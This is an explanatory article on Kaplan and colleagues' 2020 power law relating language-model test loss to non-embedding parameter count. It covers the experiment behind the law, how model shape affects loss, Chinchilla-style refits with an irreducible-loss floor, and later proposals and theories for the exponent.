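# Kaplan et al.'s 2020 power law for language-model loss and parameter count

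## The law and the experiment behind it

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the performance of a neural network to its size, to the amount of data it learns from, or to the computation its training takes. In January 2020 a group at the AI company OpenAI published several such laws for language models, the programs that predict text one piece at a time. The simplest of them concerns size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error falls as a fixed power of the number of parameters:

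L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Here L is the test loss, N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables, and N_c is a fitted constant. The exponent α_N determines how much the loss falls when N grows by a given factor.

### The quantities in the formula

A language model uses the preceding tokens in a text to assign a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In the OpenAI data, a token averaged 4.3 characters and a word averaged about 1.4 tokens.

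The transformer is the network design behind most large language models. It first looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, and the feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. An output step turns the final vector into a probability for every item in the vocabulary.

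Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and training changes them in small steps so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. N counts only the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers. For a standard transformer that is about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the vectors. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables because the trend was cleaner without them.

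Test loss measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to the true next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions and measured in nats per token. A model that always gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, while one that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 2.3 nats is about what a model would get by dividing its probability equally among ten tokens, including the true one, at every position, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

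In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows why such a law looks straight on a plot with logarithmic axes:

log L = α_N log N_c − α_N log N

This is the equation of a straight line in log N, with slope −α_N. Conversely, a constant slope on logarithmic axes over some interval means a power law over that interval, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. The power law may not hold outside the interval, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

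### Earlier measurements

Straight lines of this kind were already familiar in 2020, though mostly with data on the horizontal axis. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained language models on slices of a billion-word English corpus and searched for the best model size for each slice. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.066 for models that predict words and 0.094 to 0.095 for models that predict characters. The word models were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running memory of it. Some were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the usual choice for language before the transformer, and others had a quite different internal structure. Their exponents were almost the same, so a better design lowered the line but barely changed its slope.

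Rosenfeld et al. (2019) added model size to the formula in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. The core of their formula consists of a power-law term for data, a power-law term for parameters and a constant floor. For language models, they left word embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan et al. later did. They fitted the formula on small models and small datasets, then predicted the error of larger ones. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average. But the models in that test ranged from about 10,000 to 41 million parameters, less than four orders of magnitude, while Kaplan et al. tested models with up to 1.5 billion.

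### The experiment

The training text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to. Each link needed at least 3 "karma", Reddit's net score of approval, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The collection contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of them for testing.

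The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. A single layer of width 8 has 768 parameters (12 × 1 × 8² = 768), so the smallest were toy models. Most runs used a context of 1,024 tokens, which is the most text a model could draw on when predicting. Every standard run lasted 250,000 steps, each using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then declined gradually to zero.

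One step therefore processed 512 × 1,024 = 2¹⁹ tokens, about 524,000, and a full run processed 131 billion. The training part of WebText2 holds only about 22 billion tokens, so each model went through the same text about six times. The law is supposed to describe models with "unlimited data", meaning as much as they can use, and these runs only approximate that condition.

The quality of the approximation depends on the size of the model. Repeating text can cause overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training text but stops improving on new text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this on the full dataset, except possibly in the very largest models. From runs on smaller portions of the data, they derived a rule of thumb that a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep overfitting below the random variation between runs. That gives about 23 billion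 tokens for a billion parameters, almost exactly what they had, and about 31 billion for 1.5 billion parameters. The dataset was therefore comfortably large enough for most of the models, but began to fall short for the largest.

The same rule, with its exponent of 0.74, means that data can grow more slowly than model size. Earlier work at Baidu led to the opposite practical advice. Hestness and colleagues had found that the best model size grows roughly as the 0.7 power of the data, so data must grow faster than the model. The two groups asked slightly different questions, since Hestness's group sought the best model for a fixed dataset and Kaplan's sought the least data that would keep a model from overfitting.

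### What the formula gives

The formula applies when training has run close to convergence, the point where further steps bring almost no improvement, and the amount of data does not limit performance. Under those conditions, the network's depth and width matter little for a fixed parameter count N. Kaplan and colleagues excluded from the fit the single-layer models and the largest models that had not fully converged.

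Putting numbers in, a model with a million parameters should reach a loss of about 4.0 nats, one with a billion about 2.4, and one with 1.5 billion about 2.3. In terms of equally likely choices, that is a fall from about 55 tokens to about 10. The effect of enlarging a model depends only on the factor:

| N multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 16% |
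| 100 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 41% |
| about 9,000 | 0.50 | 50% |

The last row comes from solving 2 = k^0.076 for k, which gives 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,100. With such a small exponent, returns diminish steeply. Going from one million parameters to ten million lowers the loss by about 0.64 nats, while going from 100 million to a billion adds 100 times as many parameters and lowers it by about 0.45. These gains are still large enough to measure. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs differing only in their random starting point end up roughly 0.02 nats apart, while doubling the size of a billion-parameter model should lower its loss by about 0.12.

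The constant N_c is harder to interpret. Read literally, it is the size at which the loss would reach exactly 1 nat per token, 88 trillion parameters. But a nat per token is a unit that depends on where the tokenizer makes its cuts. Longer tokens carry more text each, so each is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up, even if the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenizer to multiply all losses by a common factor, k, and the formula absorbs such a factor entirely into the constant:

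k × (N_c / N)^α_N = (k^(1/α_N) × N_c / N)^α_N

Multiplying the loss by a constant k leaves the exponent α_N unchanged but multiplies N_c by k^(1/α_N), or about k¹³. A 10% rise in the loss per token therefore makes N_c 3.5 times as large. Measuring loss per word instead of per token would multiply the loss by 1.4 and N_c by more than 80, without changing any model. This is why Kaplan et al. gave N_c no fundamental meaning. N_c is needed to calculate a loss on WebText2 with their tokenizer, but it is not useful for comparing studies that tokenize text differently.

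The exponent generalizes better, but with a large caveat, because the formula includes no minimum loss to account for the unpredictability of text itself. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out such a minimum changed the fitted exponent nearly twofold for another family of models.

Two companion laws have the same form. When data is the limit and training stops once the test loss stops improving, the loss is proportional to the number of tokens in the dataset raised to the power −0.095. When training compute is the limit and the model is the best size for that amount of compute, the loss is proportional to the compute raised to the power −0.050.

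### Range, other designs and other text

In the body of their paper, Kaplan and colleagues report that the power law for parameter count, N, spans six orders of magnitude, compared with eight for compute and a little over two for data. The figure for N agrees with the sizes of the models, which ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, a factor of about two million. Accounts of the study sometimes give the wrong range for N. In the abstract, Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude" without specifying which.

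The fitted values are also specific to the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text with the same context length and compared them with transformers of equal N. The LSTMs did just as well on tokens near the start of the context but fell behind on later ones, which suggests that the transformer's advantage comes from using more distant text. The group also tried recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters repeatedly and so do more computation than N alone indicates. These did slightly better than standard transformers at equal N and slightly worse at equal compute.

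Evidence since 2017 has changed the picture of whether a different design only shifts the line or also changes its slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the training compute that LSTMs and transformers need to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. This widening gap means the exponents differ, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found nearly equal ones. However, the earlier study compared recurrent networks with each other and plotted loss against data rather than compute. The newer study tested no model larger than 29 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that more thorough tuning might help the LSTM. Its result also doesn't show that recurrent networks in general scale worse than transformers. In *xLSTM Scaling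 Laws* (2025), a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at equal compute, over almost five orders of magnitude.

Changing the test text affected the law much less than changing the model's design. Kaplan and colleagues tested models trained only on WebText2 on books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. The loss was higher on these collections, but it still fell as a power of N, with nearly the same exponent. Two models with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other collections, even if one had converged and the other was a larger model partway through training.

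The line for the other collections is slightly flatter than the one for WebText2 because the gap in loss stayed roughly constant in nats, growing only very slowly with model size. A constant gap becomes a larger share of the total as the loss falls, which reduces the slope on a log-log plot. With a gap of 0.3 nats, for instance, the loss would fall from 4.3 to 2.7 between a million and a billion parameters, and a straight line through those two points has an exponent of about 0.069 instead of 0.076.

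## Choosing the shape of each model

The law takes only a parameter count, N, as input, so anyone who measures or uses it must still decide how to arrange the parameters. Because N is about 12 × layers × width², a model with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters can have 6 layers of width 4,288, 48 layers of width 1,600 or 207 layers of width 768. The aspect ratios (width divided by number of layers) of these three models are 715, 33 and 3.7. A single curve L(N) can describe all three only if their losses are nearly equal.

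### Varying the shape at a fixed size

Kaplan and colleagues changed one feature of the shape at a time and kept N fixed. The number of attention heads was the easiest to vary. Heads are parallel units that divide up the attention work within a layer, and dividing the same work among more or fewer of them leaves N unchanged. Extra layers do add parameters, so the group narrowed the model whenever it deepened it. Doubling the depth means dividing the width by √2. Feed-forward size, the length to which a layer's feed-forward part temporarily stretches each vector, is normally four times the width. Raising it also requires a narrower model, because

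N ≈ 2 × width × layers × (2 × attention size + feed-forward size)

Parameter counts still differed slightly between shapes, and the group used the fitted law to correct for this.

The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes, even when the aspect ratio changed by a factor of 40. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions clearly departed from the common trend. However, depth seems to matter much more if the parameter count includes embeddings. To explain the weak effect of depth, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a deep transformer may behave like a collection of shallower ones whose outputs add up.

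### What a few percent is worth

The law itself offers a way to judge whether 3% is small. If one model's loss is higher than another's by a fraction g, the better model performs as if it had (1 + g)^(1/0.076) times as many parameters:

| Gap in loss | Equivalent factor in N |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 |
| 2% | 1.30 |
| 3% | 1.48 |
| 5% | 1.90 |
| 10% | 3.5 |

A 3% gap in loss is therefore equivalent to about a 1.5-fold difference in parameters. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to N, so a difference of that size adds substantially to the cost of training. The gap is still small compared with the effect of size over the whole experiment, where a two-millionfold increase in N cuts the loss to about a third.

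The gap is also fairly close to the noise between runs. At a loss of 2.3 nats, 3% is about 0.07 nats, while runs with different random starting points differ by about 0.02. In tests of learning-rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model, Kaplan and colleagues saw larger run-to-run differences, of about 0.05, and advised averaging several runs before trusting any smaller difference. The six-layer model's disadvantage is probably real, but one pair of runs is too few to measure it precisely.

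### Separate terms for width and depth

A more recent proposal gives width and depth their own terms. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write the loss as

L = L₀ + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + (a term that shrinks with more training data)

where m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of parameters or data can remove. The width term reflects crowding. A model represents more features of text than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, and the interference falls as 1/m.

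The argument for the depth term resembles the 2020 suggestion about collections of shallow networks. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns a token's vector in the openly available Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned the vector by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, these angles were roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The researchers infer that most layers make similar, noisy corrections whose errors partly cancel. Averaging ℓ independent errors shrinks the typical error as 1/√ℓ, and near its minimum the loss grows as the square of the error, so the depth term is proportional to 1/ℓ.

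They also fitted about 200 training runs from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, leaving the exponents free. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. Both are compatible with 1, but the depth estimate is less precise. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not derive the sum of separate terms from first principles.

The best shape follows from minimizing c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ while N stays fixed. Fixing N fixes the product m²ℓ, which can be called K, so ℓ = K/m² and the sum becomes

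c_m / m + c_ℓ m² / K

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives c_m/m² = 2c_ℓ m/K. Substituting K = m²ℓ then gives

m / ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ)

The factor of 2 arises because parameters grow with the square of width but only in proportion to depth. At the best shape, width accounts for two thirds of the size-dependent loss and depth for one third, and both parts are inversely proportional to the cube root of N. From 235 Chinchilla runs, Liu and Gore obtained c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98, which give a best aspect ratio of about 64. The same procedure on Pythia models gave about 37, so the best ratio is not the same for all models.

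The curve is flat around the optimum. Liu and Gore report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of the reducible loss, which here includes the part due to limited data. (Their rounded coefficients give a slightly narrower range, about 24 to 157.) They suggest that the 2020 experiments found little effect of shape because the models were near this optimum.

### The six-layer model as a test

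That explanation cannot cover the model with an aspect ratio of 715, which lies far outside the flat region. Liu and Gore do not apply their formula to it, but their Chinchilla coefficients are enough for a rough calculation:

| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Width term | Depth term | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4,288 | 715 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 48 × 1,600 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
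| 207 × 768 | 3.7 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Going from 48 layers to 6 should nearly double the size-dependent part of the loss, adding about 0.29 nats. Kaplan and colleagues observed a gap of at most about 0.07 nats, a quarter of that. With the Pythia coefficients, the predicted gap is even larger, at about 0.85 nats.

The most likely cause of the mismatch is the use of the formula at such a small depth. Liu and Gore expect it to hold for large, well-trained models. It omits terms that depend on width and depth together, which Liu and colleagues expect to be minor only when both dimensions are large, and six layers is a small depth. The Chinchilla models also cluster near the best ratio, so the fit used little data on very flat shapes. Differences in text, tokenizer and training could change the coefficients too. Kaplan et al. set most learning rates by a rule based on N alone and noted that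 the best rate might also depend on width. If that rule suited the 48-layer model less well, the measured gap would be too small.

### Depth against width since 2020

As early as 2020, Levine and colleagues questioned the idea that shape matters little. In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, they argued from theory that the best depth grows only as the logarithm of width, so large models should mostly become wider. Liu and colleagues point out that such a rule follows if the part of the loss due to limited depth falls exponentially with depth. If it instead falls in inverse proportion to depth, depth and width should grow in proportion.

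According to *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Tay and colleagues found in *Scale Efficiently* (2021) that a model's shape strongly affected results after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, but did not strongly affect the pretraining loss. This is compatible with the 2020 law, which concerns only the loss. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) suggests that depth helps on tasks, though its comparison covers just two models. With 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters each, a 36-layer model consistently scored higher than a 9-layer one on a set of benchmarks.

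*Gemstones*, a 2025 study led from the University of Maryland, covers a much broader range of models. The group trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072, each on 350 billion tokens. It adjusted learning rates and starting weights so that the same settings would work across shapes. For a given number of arithmetic operations, deeper models reached a lower loss, and the models ranked in the same order on four collections of web text. For a given number of hours on the group's processors, wider models tended to reach a lower loss. The training software split each layer across processors but did not assign different layers to different processors, which favors wide models. A designer can therefore choose a wide model to save training time, even where a deep one would need fewer operations.

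*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about depth. It reports on 30 trained models with 27 million to about 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417 nats, compared with 2.298 for a 32-layer one. By the 2020 law, closing that 5% gap would take almost twice the parameters. The deeper model was slightly smaller, but that explains only about 0.01 nats of the gap. Liu and Gore's formula predicts almost the same loss for both shapes, because their width-to-depth ratios of 44 and 128 are both in the flat region.

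But the result at 7 billion parameters comes from only two runs, and all 30 models used the same peak learning rate and a single random seed. Fahim and Karim's rule of using at most about 2.5 × ln(width) layers also fits their own data poorly. It would allow only 19 layers in their best 3-billion-parameter model, which had 40. That model had an aspect ratio of 61, and the best 1-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 75, both fairly close to Liu and Gore's 64.

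Better-controlled comparisons make the effect look smaller for standard transformers. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten transformer designs at about 400 million total parameters, in up to seven shapes, and tried several learning rates for each. For the standard design, going from 16 layers to 32 raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782 nats. This 0.8% increase is about the size of the seed-to-seed variation in the 2020 experiments. The deeper model did worse even though it had more non-embedding parameters, 309 million against 284 million. The same learning rate worked best for every shape of a given design, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the deep models' disadvantage, at least at this size.

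Two newer designs reversed the preference and did better with more layers. Both change the residual connections, which carry a vector past each layer and add the layer's output to it. One design uses several parallel paths instead of one, and its loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 between 16 and 32 layers. The other lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers, and its loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718 over the same range. Both kept improving up to 70 layers, but at 1.6 billion parameters the design with parallel paths no longer improved clearly with depth. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another design that did best at moderate ratios with 400 million parameters but improved steadily with depth at 1.6 billion. The weak influence of shape is therefore partly a property of the standard transformer, and the best ratio can shift with model size.

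How the best shape changes with model size is still unsettled. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers to 40, roughly as N^0.46, while width grew only as about N^0.27. Fahim and Karim say width should grow much faster than depth, and Liu and Gore say the two should grow together. Sun and colleagues tested far more shapes than the others, but they used small models that processed text byte by byte, and they did not tune the training separately for each depth. They do not offer their result as a rule for large models.

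If some models in a series have better shapes than others, the difference can distort the fitted scaling law. Over the 2020 range of N, a 3% higher loss at one end would change the exponent by only about 0.002, but over a tenfold range the change would be 0.013, a sixth of the reported 0.076. McLeish and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the exponent that relates the best model size to training compute. It fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when they refitted it using only five of their models, chosen to match Chinchilla models in size and shape and sampled at similar token counts.

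## Fitting the curve and extending it to larger models

The fitted exponent depends at least as much on the formula as on the models. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.076 by fitting a pure power law. Later groups fitted curves that level off, and most of their exponents for model size are close to 0.3.

### The 2020 fit

The 2020 power law has two fitted constants, N_c and α_N. The fit excluded one-layer and unconverged models, but Kaplan and colleagues report that including them changes the constants only slightly.

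They also tried other functions, including a logarithm. Each tenfold increase in N lowers the loss by the same number of nats under a logarithm and by the same percentage under a power law, so the two curves diverge over a wide range. The power law matched the data better, but they judged this from a plot and gave no numerical measure of fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* numerically compares a power law with an exponential, including a constant in both formulas. For loss against model size, the power law's mean squared error was 5 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's in all cases but one.

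The exponent was nearly the same across three fits in the 2020 study. The first fit and a joint fit to model size and dataset size both gave 0.076, and a fit to the learning curves gave 0.077. N_c changed more, from 8.8 × 10¹³ in the first fit to 6.4 × 10¹³ in the joint fit, but because the exponent is so small, this changes the predicted loss by only about 2.4%. In all three fitted formulas, the size-dependent loss falls toward zero as N grows, so the agreement between the fits doesn't show whether the formula needs a floor.

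### Where the straight line has to end

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the upper end of their data, but they warned that the trend must level off. Text has non-zero entropy, so even a perfect predictor could not always know the next token. They also found that their laws contradict each other at large scale.

The contradiction arises because the amount of training data grows slowly with compute. When a model has the best size for its training compute C, the 2020 laws give a loss proportional to C^−0.050. The number of training tokens, D, grows only as C^0.26, even if the model never sees the same text twice. The law for dataset size sets a lower limit on the loss for a given D, and this limit falls as D^−0.095, or roughly C^−0.025. The predicted loss therefore falls faster than this limit and eventually crosses it.

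The crossing lies near 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, at about 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Small changes in the exponents can move these scales by a factor of ten in either direction. The group concluded that its laws must break down at or before this point. It also speculated that models there would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

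If that estimate were right, the size law would fail far below 10¹² parameters. On its own, L(N) reaches 1.7 nats at about 80 billion parameters, some fifty times the size of the largest model in the 2020 experiment, so the curve would have to flatten well before that point.

### Adding a floor

The usual remedy is to add a constant, the irreducible loss E, and fit a power law only to the rest of the loss. Rosenfeld et al. had already included such a constant in 2019. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, several of whom had worked on the original law, added one for models of images, video and mathematics. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the model's distance from the true distribution.

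DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, by Hoffmann and colleagues, made the constant standard for language models. Its formula is

L = E + A / N_T^α + B / D^β

where N_T is the total number of parameters, embeddings included, and D is the number of training tokens. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Those values needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered part of the data from the published plots and found that the formula fitted it poorly. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of runs. The refit is

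L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N_T^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The exponent for data rose substantially, from 0.28 to 0.37, and the floor rose by 0.13 nats. The exponent for model size hardly moved.

### Why 0.34 and 0.076 measure different things

The Chinchilla exponent describes the reducible loss, L − E, while the 2020 exponent describes the total. To compare them, one can work out the local slope of the Chinchilla curve, which is the exponent that a plot of total loss would show at one model size. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, leaving L = E + A × N_T^−α. The local slope is then

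−d(ln L) / d(ln N_T) = α × A × N_T^−α / L = α(L − E) / L

It equals α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. As the model grows, that share shrinks and the slope shrinks with it. The original Chinchilla values give:

| Total parameters | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Reducible share | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.69 | 3.38 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 100 million | 0.77 | 2.46 | 31% | 0.11 |
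| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.04 | 17% | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 9% | 0.03 |

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives the same slopes to two decimal places, so it does not affect this comparison. On log-log axes, the slope of Chinchilla's fitted loss curve matches Kaplan et al.'s exponent of 0.076 at roughly 400 million parameters. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 therefore does not mean that its models improved with size more than four times as fast as OpenAI's.

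The bend is hard to see over a short range. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, a straight line through the two endpoints differs from the middle of the Chinchilla curve by about 0.03 nats, which is close to the variation between training runs. Between 10 million and 1 billion, the difference is about 0.17 nats, which should be obvious. The 2020 data covered a much wider range yet looked straight, partly because N excludes embedding parameters, which make up much of a small model.

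The difference matters most for extrapolation. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the loss by 16% under the 2020 law, but by only about 5% under the Chinchilla formula with unlimited data. The two studies used different texts and tokenizers, so their absolute losses are not comparable, but this gap in predicted improvement comes mainly from the floor in the Chinchilla formula.

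*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, by Barkeshli and two co-authors, describes how leaving out the constant can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. The local slope also explains this effect. If half of the loss is irreducible, a straight-line fit gives half of the true exponent, and the error grows as the loss approaches its irreducible level.

### How model size and data interact

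Both L(N) and the table above assume unlimited data. With limited data, the benefit of a larger model may depend on how much text it gets. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described the two effects with a single formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The combined formula becomes the law for N as D grows without limit, and the law for D as N grows without limit. The group chose the form to meet these two conditions, to allow for a change of tokenizer, and to make the effect of overfitting proportional to 1/D when D is large. It considered the last requirement to have much weaker theoretical support than the others. The formula fitted the data very well, except for runs on a dataset of about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took just 40 training steps.

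The outer exponent makes the two terms interact. With the fitted values, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.41 nats when the dataset has 22 billion tokens, but by only 0.16 nats when it has 1 billion. The Chinchilla formula adds its terms without an outer exponent, so the effect of model size does not depend on dataset size, and the reduction is 0.42 nats in both cases.

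A 2026 proposal from Meta combines the two. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, keep Chinchilla's terms and its floor but raise the sum to a power k:

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k between 0 and 1, more data increases the benefit of a larger model, as in the 2020 formula. Kaplan's group had mentioned almost the same expression, without the floor, in a footnote. They did not use it because it needed an extra parameter and did not have the 1/D behavior they wanted.

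Before choosing this form, Videau and colleagues tested whether model size and the amount of data interact. They used Farseer, a published set of 404 training runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, to estimate how the gain from size changed with the amount of data. In a purely additive law, that change is zero. The estimates were non-zero across the whole set, and most had the sign expected when k is below 1.

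They then fitted both formulas to smaller models and predicted the losses of larger ones. For the main Farseer data, the held-out models had 4.5 to 6.4 billion parameters.

| Training runs | Error, Chinchilla formula | Error, Skaling formula | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, main data | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.41 |
| Meta's own runs | 0.83% | 0.39% | 0.31 |
| Farseer, computer code | 0.93% | 0.67% | 0.77 |
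| Chinchilla | 1.16% | 1.28% | 0.77 |

The improvement is large on two datasets, moderate on the third and absent on the original Chinchilla runs. Videau and colleagues suggest that training recipes explain part of this variation, since poorly tuned learning rates or batch sizes can hide or distort the interaction. Their results support an interaction between N and D but don't show that Kaplan's version of it is right, because they did not test the 2020 formula.

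The new formula also makes the loss floor, E, less certain. On the main Farseer data, the fitted E fell from 0.45 under the Chinchilla formula to 0.03, and on Meta's own runs it fell from 1.75 to 1.14. The researchers do not conclude that text has almost no entropy. A smaller k makes the reducible loss decline more slowly, which can look much like a higher floor. None of the runs was large enough to distinguish the two.

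The Skaling formula also gives a smaller exponent than the Chinchilla formula. With unlimited data, its reducible loss is proportional to N^−αk, where αk is about 0.13 on the main Farseer data and 0.23 on Meta's runs, compared with 0.27 and 0.34 for the Chinchilla formula. Because E is almost zero in the Farseer fit, the law there is nearly a pure power law, as in Kaplan et al.'s 2020 law, but with a steeper slope.

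Kaplan's own formula did badly in another 2026 study. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined what happens when researchers fit a law to runs with only a few fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. At a single ratio r, D always equals rN, so the size and data terms shrink together. If their exponents are equal, the Chinchilla formula reduces to

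L = E + (A + B × r^−α) / N^α

and the data determine only the sum in parentheses, leaving A and B individually unknown. Such a fit can match its own runs closely and still fail at other ratios.

Kricheli and colleagues trained models at twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter and predicted the losses of runs outside that set. Kaplan's formula explained on average 50% of the variance in those losses, and Chinchilla's explained 78%. Random error in the fitted values was about the same for both, so they attribute the difference to systematic error. One cause was a fault in the fitting that left N_c and D_c at their random starting values in some runs of the optimizer.

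This is fairly weak evidence against the 2020 formula as Kaplan and colleagues used it. They varied N and D separately, which avoids the problem of fixed ratios. When Kricheli's group did the same, Kaplan's formula explained 91% of the variance on one collection of web text, up from 51%. The group's models were also small (5 to 77 million parameters) and had a vocabulary of 100,277. Embeddings must therefore make up most of the smallest models, and the group counted them in N, although the 2020 formula leaves them out. The result is still a reason to be wary of using the formula with the fixed-ratio runs that are common today.

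### Explanations of the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory for their laws and called the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious." The most common explanation since then is that the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. Language contains many power laws, such as Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

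A simple version of the argument treats text as a collection of separate patterns. Suppose the frequency of the j-th most common pattern is proportional to j^−(1+a), and a model with N parameters learns the n most common patterns, with n proportional to N. The remaining loss comes from the patterns it has not learned. Their combined frequency is proportional to n^−a, so

L − E ∝ N^−a

The exponent a comes from the text, so training on text with different statistics should change it. Liu and Gore cite a calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), who used language statistics to derive an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for dataset size. This range matches early language-model training, but later the loss falls more steeply, with an exponent near one third. The calculation also concerns data rather than parameters. Many of the theories behind this explanation describe linear models with a squared-error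 loss, which are far simpler than transformers.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether the loss can follow a power law when the data doesn't. A two-layer transformer was trained on random walks on a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. Each step of a walk went to a randomly chosen neighbor, and the model had to predict the next point. The main graph had 8,192 points and about 53,000 links placed at random, so neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the moves followed a power law. The loss above the floor still fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.0, and of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

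The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. It does not show whether the statistics of real text set the exponent for language models. The same study trained two-layer transformers on language and on progressively simpler imitations of it, down to text in which each token depended only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5. This suggests that the training text affects the model-size exponent.

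Liu and Gore predict instead that general features of transformers determine the exponents, while the data and the details of the design change only the coefficients. At the best balance of width and depth, their separate terms for the two combine into a reducible loss proportional to N^−1/3. They expect the same exponent for data because the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, slows learning as predictions become more confident.

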